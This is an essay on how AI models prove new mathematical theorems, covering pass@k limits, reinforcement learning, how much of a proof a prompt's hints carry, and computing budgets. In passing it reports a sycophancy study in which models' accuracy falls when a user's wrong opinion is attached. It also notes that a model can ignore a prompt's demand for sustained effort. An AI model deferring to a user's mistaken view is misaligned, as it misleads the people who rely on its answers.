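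An open problem that resists days of work is likely to be in the tail, where a model's average benchmark score is a poor guide. Tests with only a few runs per problem don't measure the tail well either. Singh and Singh (2026) prove in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* that $n$ runs per problem determine the average pass@k only for $k$ up to $n$, apart from special cases. Beyond that, very different mixtures of easy and hard problems can produce exactly the same counts. They took four sets of results from Brown and colleagues' data and asked how precisely 16 runs per problem could determine the failure rate at 1,000 runs. The highest possible rate was between 1.5 and more than 2,600 times the lowest, depending on the set. Adding more runs per problem can remove this uncertainty, which remains however many problems are added.

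Even 10,000 failed runs don't show that a model can't solve a problem. In one of those sets, Llama-3-70B-Instruct failed every attempt at 87 of 140 programming problems. Some of these may be impossible for the model, and others may need 100,000 attempts. *Rethinking LLM Pruning via Test-Time Scaling* (2026) gives the same warning about its own coverage figures.

Picking out a rare correct answer can be harder than producing it. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved 82.9% of competition mathematics problems at least once in 100 attempts, and 98.44% in 10,000. When Brown and colleagues chose the final answer by majority vote or with a scoring model, the largest improvement in accuracy over the same range was from 40.50% to 41.41%. Bay and Yearick explain that voting stalls because it settles on the model's most common answer. If that answer is wrong, more samples make voting more likely to choose it.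 Lean avoids this problem for formal proofs by checking each one. A mathematician who asks for 1,000 attempts at a proof in ordinary prose has to read them or trust something else to check them.

### Does training add abilities or make them more frequent?

If a model proves a theorem once in 1,000 attempts, it is unclear whether it has a method that it rarely uses or found by luck a proof it couldn't otherwise produce. Researchers have argued over a closely related question about reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts problems, a verifier marks the answers, and training makes answers like the correct ones more probable. The model before this stage is called the base model.

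*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with the same models after reinforcement learning, on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained versions did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts.

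Training can raise a model's score on one attempt but lower its score on many. Suppose a base model can solve 80% of problems, each with a 2% chance per attempt, and after training it can solve only 60%, each with a 50% chance. Counting a problem as solved if any attempt succeeds, the score rises from 1.6% to 30% with one attempt but falls from nearly 80% to 60% with 256.

Yue and colleagues conclude that training mostly makes existing solutions more frequent. They also found, in a test on only two problems, that the base model assigned fairly high probability to the trained model's answers. A model trained instead on a stronger model's written solutions improved its score at every number of attempts.

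*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) proposes a mechanism for the losses. A common training method samples a small group of answers to each problem and compares them. If all the answers are wrong, the problem contributes almost no direct training signal. With groups of eight and a 1% success rate, this happens 92% of the time. Training on easier problems changes the same weights and can make correct answers to the harder problem even less likely. Zhou reduced the losses by keeping the model close to its original behaviour on problems where all eight initial samples failed.

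The main objection to Yue and colleagues is that pass@k gives credit for a right number reached by bad reasoning. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) had another model check the reasoning several times and accepted an answer only if both the reasoning and the final number were correct. By this standard, the trained model stayed ahead of the base model at up to 1,024 attempts on two recent sets of competition problems, though it showed no improvement on one of the other benchmarks.

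This stricter standard is the relevant one for proofs, which consist entirely of reasoning. But Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection and read a sample of the reasoning. The base model had reached the answer by correct reasoning at least once on 24 of 25 hard school-level questions and 5 of 6 competition questions. The researchers saw the same reversal in programming, where a bad solution is very unlikely to pass every test by luck. Right answers reached by faulty reasoning probably explain some of the base models' lead in mathematics but not all of the reversal.

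*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest counterexample. Sun and colleagues invented a programming language for puzzles based on an old online game, so that no model could have seen solutions in it. On one family of puzzles, a model with 4 billion parameters failed all 128 attempts at each puzzle. Training that rewarded only complete solutions produced no improvement. Sun and colleagues then gave partial credit for each test a program passed, and later switched to pass-or-fail rewards. The model still solved fewer than 1% of puzzles for about 450 more training steps, then quickly learned to solve them all.

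It is debatable whether this ability was new. At the experiment's default settings, those 450 steps involve roughly 350,000 attempts, so training could find and reinforce a solution far too rare to appear in 128 attempts. In practice, though, the trained model could do something the base model couldn't with any ordinary number of attempts.

Other experiments suggest that the result depends on what the model could do before training. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught a small model to solve arithmetic puzzles by working forwards, backwards or both. After reinforcement learning, the model with both methods solved at least 95% of harder puzzles, mainly because it had learned when to use each. Models with only one method levelled off at about 50–60%, and none developed the missing one. *OMEGA* (2025) likewise found that training improved separate mathematical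 skills, but accuracy stayed near zero on most problems that needed a new strategy. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports real gains at 128 attempts, but only when the training problems were slightly beyond what the model could already do.

A little outside help can change the effect of reinforcement learning. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary reinforcement learning lowered the average score at 256 attempts by half a point. They then ran three rounds in which a teacher model first supplied worked solutions to about 20 problems near the limit of the model's ability. The score rose to 9.8 points above the base model's.

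*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) argues that the answer to the dispute depends on what the model can already do. If complete solutions already turn up in a feasible number of attempts, training can make them common. If the model can carry out every step but almost never combines them, training may need help to get started. If some of the steps are missing, the model has to learn those first. In small models, Qu found that mastering every step was not enough when no complete solution ever appeared during training, but a modest number of worked examples combining the steps could make later training succeed. Naskręcki's problem looks like a mixture of the second and third cases, since the failed runs reached several steps but hardly ever the last.

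Most of these experiments used models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and problems with known answers, so the results may not carry over to the models that prove new theorems. If they do, one verified proof in 1,000 attempts is a sign that further training could make such proofs routine. Because of the losses that Zhou describes, a newer model could also be better on average and still fail to repeat a rare proof that its predecessor once found.

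## How much of the solution can a prompt contain?

A mathematician who has seen a proof will struggle to write the prompt they would have written before seeing it. They now know whether the statement is true, which version of the question to ask and which ideas lead nowhere, and some of that knowledge can easily get into the prompt even if they try to give nothing away.

A key lemma is the most obvious thing a prompt can carry over from a long session. Jang and Ryu used one prompt to extend their result on Nesterov's method from continuous time to the actual algorithm, and that prompt contained the whole continuous-time proof. The formulation of the problem can matter too. In *Statistical Proof as a Window into Human-AI Collaboration*, Sun, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked a model for the variance of an estimate used in genetics. Their problem treats gene effects as fixed, but most of the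 literature treats them as random, and the model solved the random version even when the prompt described the fixed one. It derived the correct formula once the prompt also included an instruction not to use the random version. People usually learn that a prompt needs such an instruction by seeing the model make the mistake.

A prompt can also contain part of the solution by indicating whether to look for a proof or a counterexample. After Alpöge announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in July 2026, someone told ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Pro about it and asked whether a related statement, the Gaussian moments conjecture, might therefore have a small counterexample. According to *Small Counterexamples to the Gaussian Moments Conjecture* (2026), the model constructed one with four variables without further human input. The Gaussian moments conjecture implies the Jacobian conjecture, so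 Alpöge's counterexample meant that both were false. The prompt gave the model this information, and nobody could have written that prompt before Alpöge's announcement. A second prompt then gave Claude Fable 5 the four-variable example as a hint, and the model found a counterexample with three variables.

A prompt can also help by leaving out approaches that have failed. A mathematician's first prompt might list five approaches. By the fourth day, four of them have failed, and the new prompt mentions only the fifth. If the model picks a listed approach at random, it is five times as likely to start on the right one with the new prompt, even though every word of that prompt was already in the old one.

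### The value of a hint in bits

Finding a route to a proof can be expensive when following it is cheap. One way to measure how much of the search a hint saves is to compare success rates. If a hint raises the success rate from $p_0$ to $p_1$, its value is

$$\log_2\frac{p_1}{p_0}\ \text{bits}$$

A hint worth one bit doubles the success rate, so it halves the average number of attempts needed for a first success. The values of successive hints add, so if a second hint raises the rate further, from $p_1$ to $p_2$, the two together are worth $\log_2(p_2/p_0)$. A misleading hint that lowers the success rate has a negative value. No success rate can exceed 1, so a hint can be worth at most $\log_2(1/p_0)$, which is one bit for a model that already proves the theorem half the time.

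Suppose a proof requires eight decisions, each with four equally likely options, and only one combination works. There are $4^8 = 65{,}536$ routes, so a model choosing at random succeeds once in 65,536 attempts. A prompt that names three of the correct choices leaves five decisions and $4^5 = 1{,}024$ routes. The success rate rises 64-fold, so the three choices are worth 6 bits. The same calculation works for other kinds of hint:

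| What the prompt adds | Routes left | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 65,536 | 0 bits |
| One wrong option ruled out at each decision | 6,561 | 3.3 bits |
| Three correct choices | 1,024 | 6 bits |
| Two wrong options ruled out at each decision | 256 | 8 bits |
| The whole route | 1 | 16 bits |

A prompt that rules out two wrong options at each decision helps more than one that names three correct choices, even though it states no part of the proof. A list of things to avoid can therefore contain much of what the model found out in a long session.

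The value of a hint has little to do with its length. Kerger's ten-page prompt may have carried fewer bits than its size suggests, because much of it consisted of instructions to be careful and persistent. The word "disprove" alone can carry several bits. Suppose a famous conjecture is false, and a model asked to settle it looks for a counterexample in one attempt out of 32. Telling the model to disprove the conjecture then provides 5 bits.

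Real proofs are more complicated than the example. A model doesn't choose evenly among its options. Naming a choice that it already makes 90% of the time provides only 0.15 bits, but naming one that it makes 1% of the time provides 6.6. Decisions also depend on each other, so one good hint may make the next three choices obvious, in which case a second hint about them adds nothing. Many theorems have several proofs, and a model can notice a dead end and turn back within the same attempt.

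The example also assumes that a model on the right route carries out every step correctly. If it gets each of the eight steps right 70% of the time, it will succeed only about 6% of the time even when the prompt gives the whole route. The prompt is still worth 16 bits, although the model usually fails, because without it the success rate would be about one in 1.1 million.

In practice, $p_0$ is hard to measure. If a model fails twenty times from the bare statement, its success rate could still be as high as 14% at the usual 95% confidence level. If the prompt with the hint works 25% of the time, those failures show only that the hint is worth at least 0.8 bits. To show that it is worth at least 6 bits, a tester would need about 770 failures in a row. The result would also apply only to the model tested, since a newer model might find the same idea unaided.

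### Removing hints from a finished proof

The closest thing to a measurement of this kind on a new theorem comes from Rawal and Zhivotovskiy. Their theorem is about learning from examples. A learner receives $n$ examples with correct labels and knows that the true labelling rule belongs to some class of rules. It splits the examples into three equal blocks, picks for each block a rule from the class that fits it perfectly, and labels new cases by majority vote. The theorem gives a constant $C$ such that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the error rate of the vote is at most

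$$C\,\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{n}$$

where $d$ measures how flexible the class is. This is the best possible bound apart from the constant. Zhivotovskiy and three co-authors had conjectured it in 2024, when they could prove it only with an extra, very slowly growing factor.

Rawal found the first proof, using GPT-5.5 Pro only to check intermediate calculations and look for local simplifications. The proof was long, and the two mathematicians wanted a shorter one. They compressed it into an outline and wrote a prompt containing the problem and a short list of hints. Then they repeatedly removed hints and reran the prompt to see whether GPT-5.5 Pro could still recover the main steps in some runs.

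Three key hints remained in the prompt. The first is to reduce the theorem to a question about how much the errors of two rules overlap. The vote is wrong about a case only if at least two of the three chosen rules are wrong about it, so it is enough to show that the error sets $E_1$ and $E_2$ of two rules rarely overlap much. The hint is to show this by bounding the moments of the overlap, which are the averages of its powers.

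The second hint is an identity. Draw $q$ random test cases $X_1,\ldots,X_q$. The $q$-th moment of the overlap is the probability that all of them fall in both error sets. Because the two rules come from separate blocks of examples, this equals the average of a square:

$$\mathbb{E}\,P(E_1\cap E_2)^q = \mathbb{E}\,p_q(X_1,\ldots,X_q)^2$$

The third hint is to study the probability that a rule is wrong about one test case given that it is wrong about all the previous ones. Multiplying these conditional probabilities gives $p_q$, the probability that a single rule is wrong about all $q$ cases.

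The model still had to show that the conditional probabilities are rarely large, and to combine them without reintroducing the unwanted factor. That is substantial work, but the three hints had settled the overall plan. The prompt also ruled out bounds with extra logarithmic factors, which kept the model from stopping at the known result.

On 8 June 2026, Rawal and Zhivotovskiy tested the bare statement on GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, and neither produced a complete proof. In tests that day, the prompt with the surviving hints "sometimes" produced versions of the main recursive construction, which combines the conditional probabilities. They describe the bare-statement test as informal and give no success rates, so nobody can calculate how many bits of information the hints supplied. The two tests also used different standards, because a version of the main construction is less than a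 complete proof, and some failed attempts from the bare statement may also have contained useful pieces.

Testing hints by removing them one at a time can make a useful hint look unnecessary. Suppose a prompt works 30% of the time, and removing a hint lowers this to 10%. Three runs without the hint will still include at least one success 27% of the time, and the tester may then conclude that the hint was unnecessary. A hint can also look unnecessary because another hint in the prompt implies it.

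Still, the experiment is good evidence that a few lines of a prompt can hold the decisive part of a proof. It also shows that a prompt full of human ideas can lead to something new. Rawal's original argument sorted the conditional probabilities by size into many levels and added up the contributions of all possible combinations. One run of the hinted prompt led to a single recursion that replaces this bookkeeping in the published proof. The model had not found a proof from the theorem's statement alone, but it helped improve the proof once it had the plan.

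### Strategy hints in statistical proofs

Sun and colleagues tried different kinds of guidance on GPT-5.4 Thinking, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. They took eight problems from research in statistics and arranged them in four pairs. In each pair one problem went well and a related one went badly. Six of their tests bear directly on hints:

| Task | Guidance added to the problem | Result |
|---|---|---|
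| Scaling of a measure of joint extremes | Four keywords | Unsuitable strategy, flawed proof |
| The same task | Two hints about strategy | Correct proof |
| Prediction error with one outside data source | Two papers and what to take from each | Sharper, more informative bound |
| Equivalence of privacy measures | Reminder of one assumption | Correct and complete proof |
| Large-sample behaviour of a genetic estimate | Two papers and what to take from each | Hardest steps assumed or left unjustified |
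| Prediction error with many outside sources | Three papers and what to take from each | Bound containing quantities never worked out |

The first task concerns copulas, functions that describe how random quantities depend on each other. The model had to prove that a certain limit doesn't depend on a scaling parameter $\gamma$. Given only the problem and its background, it wrote a long derivation with no obvious calculation errors but left out conditions the argument needed. The model succeeded when given hints to compare the expressions for two values of $\gamma$, and to show that their difference becomes smaller than any chosen $\varepsilon$ by splitting it into pieces with the triangle inequality. It split the difference into three pieces and bounded each by $\varepsilon/3$.

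Students learn this technique in a first course on analysis, so the model must have known it. The hint helped by identifying it as the one to use. Given keywords from the right field ("copula", "tail dependence" and two similar terms) but no technique, the model tried to squeeze the limit between two others instead. The hints also included an instruction to state what kind of convergence was being assumed, which was close to what the failed proof had lacked. The problem asked for suitable conditions as well as a proof, so this instruction contained part of the answer.

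The privacy task is odder because its hint contained no new mathematics. The question was whether several privacy measures carry the same information when a system protects data by adding symmetric random noise. The model answered a more general question, in which the noise need not be symmetric, and concluded that one of the measures is weaker. A follow-up message repeated the symmetry assumption from the original prompt and told the model to reconsider its conclusion. This indicated that the assumption mattered and that the conclusion was suspect, which only someone who had spotted the mistake could have pointed out.

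A reference can be an efficient hint because a title that takes up one line of a prompt can point to a method that fills a paper. For the problem with one outside data source, Sun and colleagues named two papers without reproducing their arguments. Before that, the model had used crude bounds for quantities it could have calculated exactly, and had assumed some limits it should have derived. With the references, it calculated those quantities and used a bound only where no exact expression was available.

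The same kind of guidance failed on longer proofs. For the genetic estimate, all three models received references and wrote something with the outline of a proof, but Gemini added assumptions that were not in the problem, GPT-5.4 Thinking assumed a variance it should have derived, and Claude Opus 4.6 proved a result about a different target. In the problem with many outside sources, the model replaced two difficult error calculations with matrices it never worked out. These failures fit the calculation above, in which a complete route still gave a success rate of only 6% because the model had to carry out each step correctly.

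Sun and colleagues conclude that the models were much better at executing a strategy than at choosing one. They compare individual outputs instead of success rates, so some of the differences could be due to chance, though they report that the three models behaved similarly. Stronger models have since appeared and may choose strategies better. The distinction between failing to choose a good strategy and failing to execute it should still be useful for later models, because a hint about strategy can fix only the first kind of failure.

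### Re-deriving the Jacobian counterexample

The Jacobian conjecture is a good test of how much easier a route becomes in hindsight, because the answer is short and the original search is largely hidden. A polynomial map takes a point such as $(x,y,z)$ and returns a new point whose coordinates are polynomials in $x$, $y$ and $z$. Its Jacobian determinant measures how the map stretches space near each point. The map can be reversed locally wherever the determinant isn't zero. The conjecture, as stated in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (Tao, 2026), is that a polynomial map whose determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere can be reversed as a whole by another polynomial map.

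Ott-Heinrich Keller posed the question in 1939. Roytburg (2026), in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*, reported that Alpöge's map in three dimensions has Jacobian determinant −2 everywhere but sends three different points to the same place, so no map can reverse it. Anyone can check both properties with routine algebra. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, confirmed them almost at once in Isabelle, a proof checker similar to Lean.

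Arno van den Essen had worked on the conjecture since 1985 and wanted to know how someone could have found the map without AI. van den Essen (2026), in *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, reaches essentially the same map in a few pages of hand calculation. The starting point was a remark by a former student, Stefan Maubach, about the third coordinate of Alpöge's map, which is

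$$x\,(2-3xy-x^2z)$$

This expression is a product of two polynomials. A reversible polynomial map can't have such a coordinate, because composing the map with its inverse would turn the product into the single variable $x$, which doesn't factor. So it is enough to find a map with constant determinant and a coordinate that factors.

Van den Essen took $x+x^2y+x^3z$ as the third coordinate and assumed that the other two contain $z$ only to the first power. The determinant is then a quadratic in $z$. Its $z^2$ and $z$ terms have to vanish, and the rest has to be a nonzero constant. Whenever these conditions left a choice open, he took the simplest option. For instance, at one point he needed a polynomial of the form $1+x\,\tilde u(x,y)$ and tried $1+\lambda xy$. At the end only $\lambda$ was left, and it had to satisfy

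$$9\lambda^2+12\lambda+4=0$$

so $\lambda=-\tfrac23$. The resulting map has determinant $-\tfrac19$ and differs from Alpöge's only by a rescaling of the coordinates.

The derivation uses no AI, but its first and most important choice, the shape of the third coordinate, came from looking at Alpöge's counterexample. Van den Essen writes that he at first thought it too much to hope that the simpler polynomial $x+x^2y$ could be part of a counterexample in three dimensions, but he later saw that it can. Before July, nobody could have known that always taking the simplest option would lead to a counterexample. An expert with decades of experience needed only one coordinate of the answer to reduce a problem open since 1939 to a few pages of algebra.

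SonOfLilit tried something similar with a model in an informal experiment, described in *How to Get a Fable CoT for the Jacobian Conjecture Refutation*. The aim was to see a chain of thought that could lead to the counterexample, since nobody had published one. One copy of Claude Fable saw the counterexample and wrote a spoiler-free guide to finding it. A second copy started with an empty context and followed the guide. If the second copy succeeded, the first removed details from the guide. If it failed, the first read its status report, worked out where it had gone wrong and changed the guide to prevent the mistake.

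SonOfLilit lists the main ideas that came out of this process:

- Avoid the standard simplified forms of the problem, because they make a simple counterexample look complicated.
- Search in three dimensions, not two.
- Look for a map that sends three points to one, because two to one will not work.
- Build the map from two simpler ones whose determinants are $x$ and $c/x$. These multiply to the constant $c$, and all the trouble is confined to the places where $x=0$.

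The last idea is close to a blueprint, and each of the others rules out a large part of the search. A guide that avoids spoilers by never printing the polynomials can still contain most of the decisions. The full prompt that worked is longer than this list, and a commenter called it "extremely dense". SonOfLilit doubted that Fable could succeed consistently from the summary alone, but stopped simplifying when it was time to sleep, so a shorter prompt may also work. The post links to one successful run and gives no success rate. Its author, who is not a mathematician, chose the procedure and judged whether the second copy was getting sidetracked, while the mathematical hints came from a model that had seen the answer.

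The experiment can't show how Claude found the counterexample, because the first copy worked backwards from the result and may have invented a route that the original session never took. Little about that session is public. Alpöge credited the mathematician Akhil Mathew with suggesting the problem, and did not respond when Roytburg asked for comment. The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem* reported that Naskręcki cautioned that the prompt was not a one-liner. In August a footnote in Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) added that the prompt included encouragement similar to "keep going" and "believe in yourself", which may increase effort but contains no mathematics.

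Neither Alpöge nor Anthropic appears to have published the transcript since. Without it, outsiders can't tell whether Alpöge told Claude to look for a counterexample, whether he suggested three dimensions, or how many attempts failed. Each of these affects how much of the discovery to credit to the model alone.

### Is a warm-up problem a hint?

Lupsasca's question about black holes is harder to classify because the extra text was a question rather than part of the answer. GPT-5 Pro at first found only trivial symmetries, and found the nontrivial ones after solving the flat-space version. Bubeck and colleagues report that the failed attempt took 5 minutes 13 seconds, the flat-space warm-up 10 minutes 27 seconds, and the successful attempt 18 minutes 9 seconds.

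A symmetry here is a transformation that turns every solution of the equation into another solution. For a black hole with mass $M$ and spin parameter $a$, the equation is

$$\partial_r\big[\Delta\,\partial_r\psi\big]+\partial_x\big[(1-x^2)\,\partial_x\psi\big]=0,\qquad \Delta=r^2-2Mr+a^2$$

and the warm-up was the equation

$$\partial_\rho^2\psi+\frac1\rho\,\partial_\rho\psi+\partial_z^2\psi=0$$

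The second looks like a much easier relative of the first. In fact the two are equivalent outside the black hole. Substituting

$$\rho=\sqrt{\Delta\,(1-x^2)},\qquad z=(r-M)\,x$$

turns the black hole equation into the flat one, apart from an overall factor. So the symmetries of the flat equation, written in the black hole's coordinates, are the symmetries that Lupsasca wanted. By the time he repeated his question, the model's own reply had put them into the context window. It still had to find the change of coordinates or do equivalent work, and Lupsasca mentions such a coordinate map as one way that the model may have reached its answer.

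One could argue that this was no hint, because the message gave no symmetry and mentioned no substitution, and the model did all the mathematics. Setting the mass and spin to zero is also a standard first step for a physicist, even one who doesn't know what the full answer looks like. But Lupsasca already knew from his own research that the black hole equation has three nontrivial symmetries. Someone who believed the model's first answer would have had no reason to ask again. And of all the easier problems one could pose, the warm-up was one with the same symmetry structure as the original.

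The definition in bits counts anything that raises the success rate, including encouragement or a larger computing budget, so it can't show how much of the solution a prompt contains. A more useful test is what the person had to know to write the message. Anyone could have proposed the flat-space case without knowing the solution, and a general instruction to solve the simplest special case first might have produced it automatically. By that test the warm-up is good elicitation, and the success is evidence of what the model could already do. Van den Essen's starting polynomial doesn't pass, because it came from the answer. Lupsasca's decision to try again is somewhere in between, because he knew from his own result that the first reply was wrong.

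All this assumes that the warm-up made the difference, but a model with a 50% chance of success on every attempt would fail and then succeed a quarter of the time. A better test would be to ask the question ten times with no warm-up, ten times after the flat-space problem, and ten times after an unrelated problem of similar length. Comparing the two warm-ups would show whether the model needed this particular mathematics or just benefited from working on another problem first.

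Later accounts of the episode differ in which steps they include. Latent Space's *Doing Vibe Physics* includes the failure and the warm-up, and reports that Mark Chen of OpenAI had pushed Lupsasca to try the problem again in this way. It gives the time for the successful answer as eleven minutes instead of eighteen. OpenAI's *How Alex Lupsasca learned to trust AI for real physics* (2026) keeps the eighteen minutes but leaves out the failure and the warm-up, and says that Lupsasca gave the model the equation "with minimal guidance". Anyone who read only that account would mistake the two steps for a single prompt, and would probably be surprised to get the wrong answer when they tried it.

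## How do wording and computing budget change a single-prompt run?

A prompt that contains no part of a proof can also make the model more likely to find it, by getting the model to search longer or check its work better. With a large enough computing budget, a model can try an approach, find the error and start again many times after a single message. It can do this in its chain of thought, among parallel agents or in exchanges with a proof checker.

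In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) gave five AI models one attempt at each of 68 open problems. An attempt could last up to 72 hours and cost up to $300. The model could test Lean proofs, delegate to subagents, keep notes and consult an offline library of 476,000 papers. Nobody intervened, so each attempt was a single-prompt run, but it could involve more trial and error than Ryu's three evenings on Nesterov's method.

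### The cycle double cover prompt

In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem from the 1970s about graphs. A graph is a set of points joined by lines called edges, and a cycle is a closed loop of edges. The outlines of a cube's six faces are cycles, and every edge of the cube belongs to exactly two of them. The conjecture is that every graph has a collection of cycles in which each edge belongs to exactly two, unless the graph contains a bridge, which is an edge that lies on no cycle.

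OpenAI published the prompt, about two pages long, as *Prompt used for "A proof of the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture"*.

| Part of the prompt | What OpenAI asked for | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | An exact theorem, with a list of partial results that don't count | A higher bar for stopping |
| Assumption | Take it that a complete affirmative proof exists | Information about the direction |
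| Agents | Up to 64 at once, working on different approaches | Effort and variety |
| Blocked routes | Leave an approach that ends in a lemma as hard as the conjecture, unless a new idea turns up | Better use of effort |
| Audit | Check every candidate proof for seven named kinds of error | Effort and some knowledge of the subject |
| Persistence | Work for at least eight hours and start new rounds after failures | Effort |
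| Web search | Look up background only, and don't answer that the problem is open | One less reason to stop |

One prompt can start 512 hours of work if it runs 64 agents for eight hours each. If each agent has a 2% chance of finding a proof and the agents are independent, the prompt will succeed 73% of the time. That figure is much lower when the agents all follow the same attractive idea, because they then tend to fail together. OpenAI tried to prevent this by telling the coordinating agent to hide the favoured approach from most of the others at first, and to move agents to other approaches when too many converged.

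More agents also produce more false proofs. Suppose that 30% of the 64 agents return a wrong proof and 2% return a right one. That gives about 19 wrong proofs and one right one, so picking at random gives a correct proof about 6% of the time. If an audit rejects 95% of the wrong proofs and passes 90% of the right ones, more than half of the proofs that survive will be correct. The audit in OpenAI's prompt covered errors specific to the problem, such as mistaking a closed trail that repeats an edge for a cycle, or using a reduction that creates a bridge. An expert could have listed these errors before anyone had a proof.

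A model can ignore the prompt's demand for eight hours of work. Developers can control the budget more directly. They can cut the reasoning off at a limit, or extend it by blocking the marker that ends it and inserting the word "Wait". OpenAI's document contains only the prompt, so it doesn't show how long the model worked or how many agents it used. The prompt's instructions about stopping also conflict. One passage allows the model to report its strongest partial result if no proof survives the audit, but a later one forbids partial results.

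Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, said in Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* that most of the prompt is there to make the model put in the effort. The main exception is the assumption that an affirmative proof exists. In Alon, Bloom and colleagues' *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, Timothy Gowers estimates that a hint of this kind gives roughly one bit of information, or more when the answer is surprising. Here the answer was the expected one, and if the model would have looked for a proof 80% of the time anyway, the assumption gave it about 0.3 bits.

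OpenAI could write this assumption without knowing whether it was true. Someone unsure of the direction can send one prompt asking for a proof and another asking for a disproof, using about twice the compute. But a wrong assumption can hurt the model's performance. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) compared questions asked alone with the same questions accompanied by someone's opinion. A correct opinion raised accuracy at every level of difficulty, and an incorrect one lowered it. When the incorrect opinion was presented in the most damaging way, accuracy on the hardest questions fell to 5%.

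OpenAI's document reports no runs with parts of the prompt removed, so some of the instructions may have been unnecessary. *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) gives a reason to suspect this. It tested models on conjectures about sequences of whole numbers and found that more sophisticated agent loops didn't raise the score. But those conjectures had mostly received little attention, and elaborate coordination may matter more on a problem where the obvious approaches have failed.

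### Success rate and computing budget

OpenAI has measured the effect of computing budget on one famous problem. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs of points can be exactly distance 1 apart if there are $n$ points in the plane. Evenly spaced points on a line give $n-1$ pairs, and a square grid gives about $2n$. By rescaling the grid, Erdős obtained

$$n^{1+C/\log\log n}$$

pairs for some constant $C$. This grows only slightly faster than $n$, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do substantially better. In May 2026, as OpenAI's *An OpenAI model has disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry* reports, an internal model found arrangements with at least $n^{1+\delta}$ pairs for a fixed $\delta>0$. Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, then showed that $\delta=0.014$ works.

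The points of Erdős's grid correspond to the Gaussian integers, the numbers $a+bi$ where $a$ and $b$ are integers. The model replaced these with a sequence of larger and larger number systems, which contain many more numbers of absolute value 1. Adding such a number to a point gives another point at distance 1, so having more of these numbers gives more pairs of points at that distance.

Alon and colleagues note that the model generated the mathematics "in one shot" and that people then used Codex to improve the exposition. In the OpenAI Podcast's episode *How a reasoning model cracked an 80-year-old math problem*, the researchers say they asked the question with no scaffold to steer the search. The model could browse the web and run Python. It started by looking up "unit" in the Cambridge dictionary, and its chain of thought was about 125 pages long.

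After verifying the proof, OpenAI measured how often its models solved the problem with different amounts of test-time compute, and published the curve. The researchers said on the OpenAI Podcast that the success rate rose with the budget and reached about 50% at the largest one, but they mentioned no other point on the curve. Because OpenAI ran these tests after the first success, the 50% rate is better evidence than a single announced proof. It also suggests that the original result would not have needed much luck if the model had the largest budget.

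Extra reasoning tends to bring diminishing gains. According to ARC Prize, an organisation that runs reasoning benchmarks, OpenAI reported that the accuracy of its early reasoning model o1 on school competition problems rose linearly as computation rose exponentially. If each doubling added five percentage points, going from 10% to 50% would take eight doublings, or 256 times the computation. Seven separate attempts at 10% each would give a 52% chance of at least one success for seven times the computation.

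Separate attempts are therefore a better use of compute in this example, if a verifier can pick out the correct proof. But they are useless if short runs never succeed. The low end of OpenAI's curve is the important part here because it would show whether a long chain of reasoning was necessary or just one of several effective ways to use the compute.

Less direct evidence also suggests that larger budgets help. Balachandran and colleagues found that models trained to use more computation while answering did better on every task in the study. In Adamczewski's tests, models resolved 30% of 492 conjectures at $50 per attempt, and the best model resolved 44% of a random subset of 100 at $200. Some of that difference may come from the choice of model. Even with $300, models resolved few of the 68 much harder problems that Adamczewski and Bloom selected. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra resolved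 two and the other four models resolved none. Those scores may understate the models' mathematical ability, since a model could find a correct argument but fail to write it in Lean.

When the budget setting stays the same, a longer run can be a sign of trouble. Huang (2026), in *Autonomous disproofs of the sum-product conjecture over ℝ with GPT-5.5 Pro*, ran the same three prompts eight times. The prompts asked for a plan, then a proof, then a review, and nobody responded to the model's replies in between. Erdős and Endre Szemerédi conjectured that for any finite set of numbers, the number of different sums of pairs, the number of different products, or both must be nearly as large as possible. For example, the numbers from 1 to $n$ have few different sums but many products, while powers of 2 have few products but many sums. Four mathematicians inspired by the unit distance result had just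 disproved the conjecture for real numbers.

GPT-5.5 Pro produced a correct disproof in seven of the eight trials. OpenAI had released the model before the human proof appeared, and Huang disabled web search, so it couldn't have copied the answer. The successful trials used 125,300 reasoning tokens on average. The failed one used 182,200, more than any other:

| | Average of seven successes | Failed trial |
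|---|---|---|
| Plan | 62,500 tokens | 61,800 tokens |
| Proof | 45,300 | 64,000 |
| Review | 17,400 | 56,400 |

In the failed trial, the model started with a bad plan and spent the later rounds trying to make it work. Another trial also started badly, but the model recovered during the second round and succeeded after 162,000 tokens. Difficulty probably caused both the failure and the long reasoning, so these logs alone don't show that long reasoning causes failure. To find out what a larger budget does, testers have to set the budget themselves, as OpenAI did for its curve.

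### The prompt for Erdős problem 1196

Liam Price's prompt of April 2026 was much shorter than OpenAI's. The problem he chose concerns primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another. The primes are an example. Erdős gave every primitive set $A$ a score,

$$\sum_{a\in A}\frac{1}{a\log a}$$

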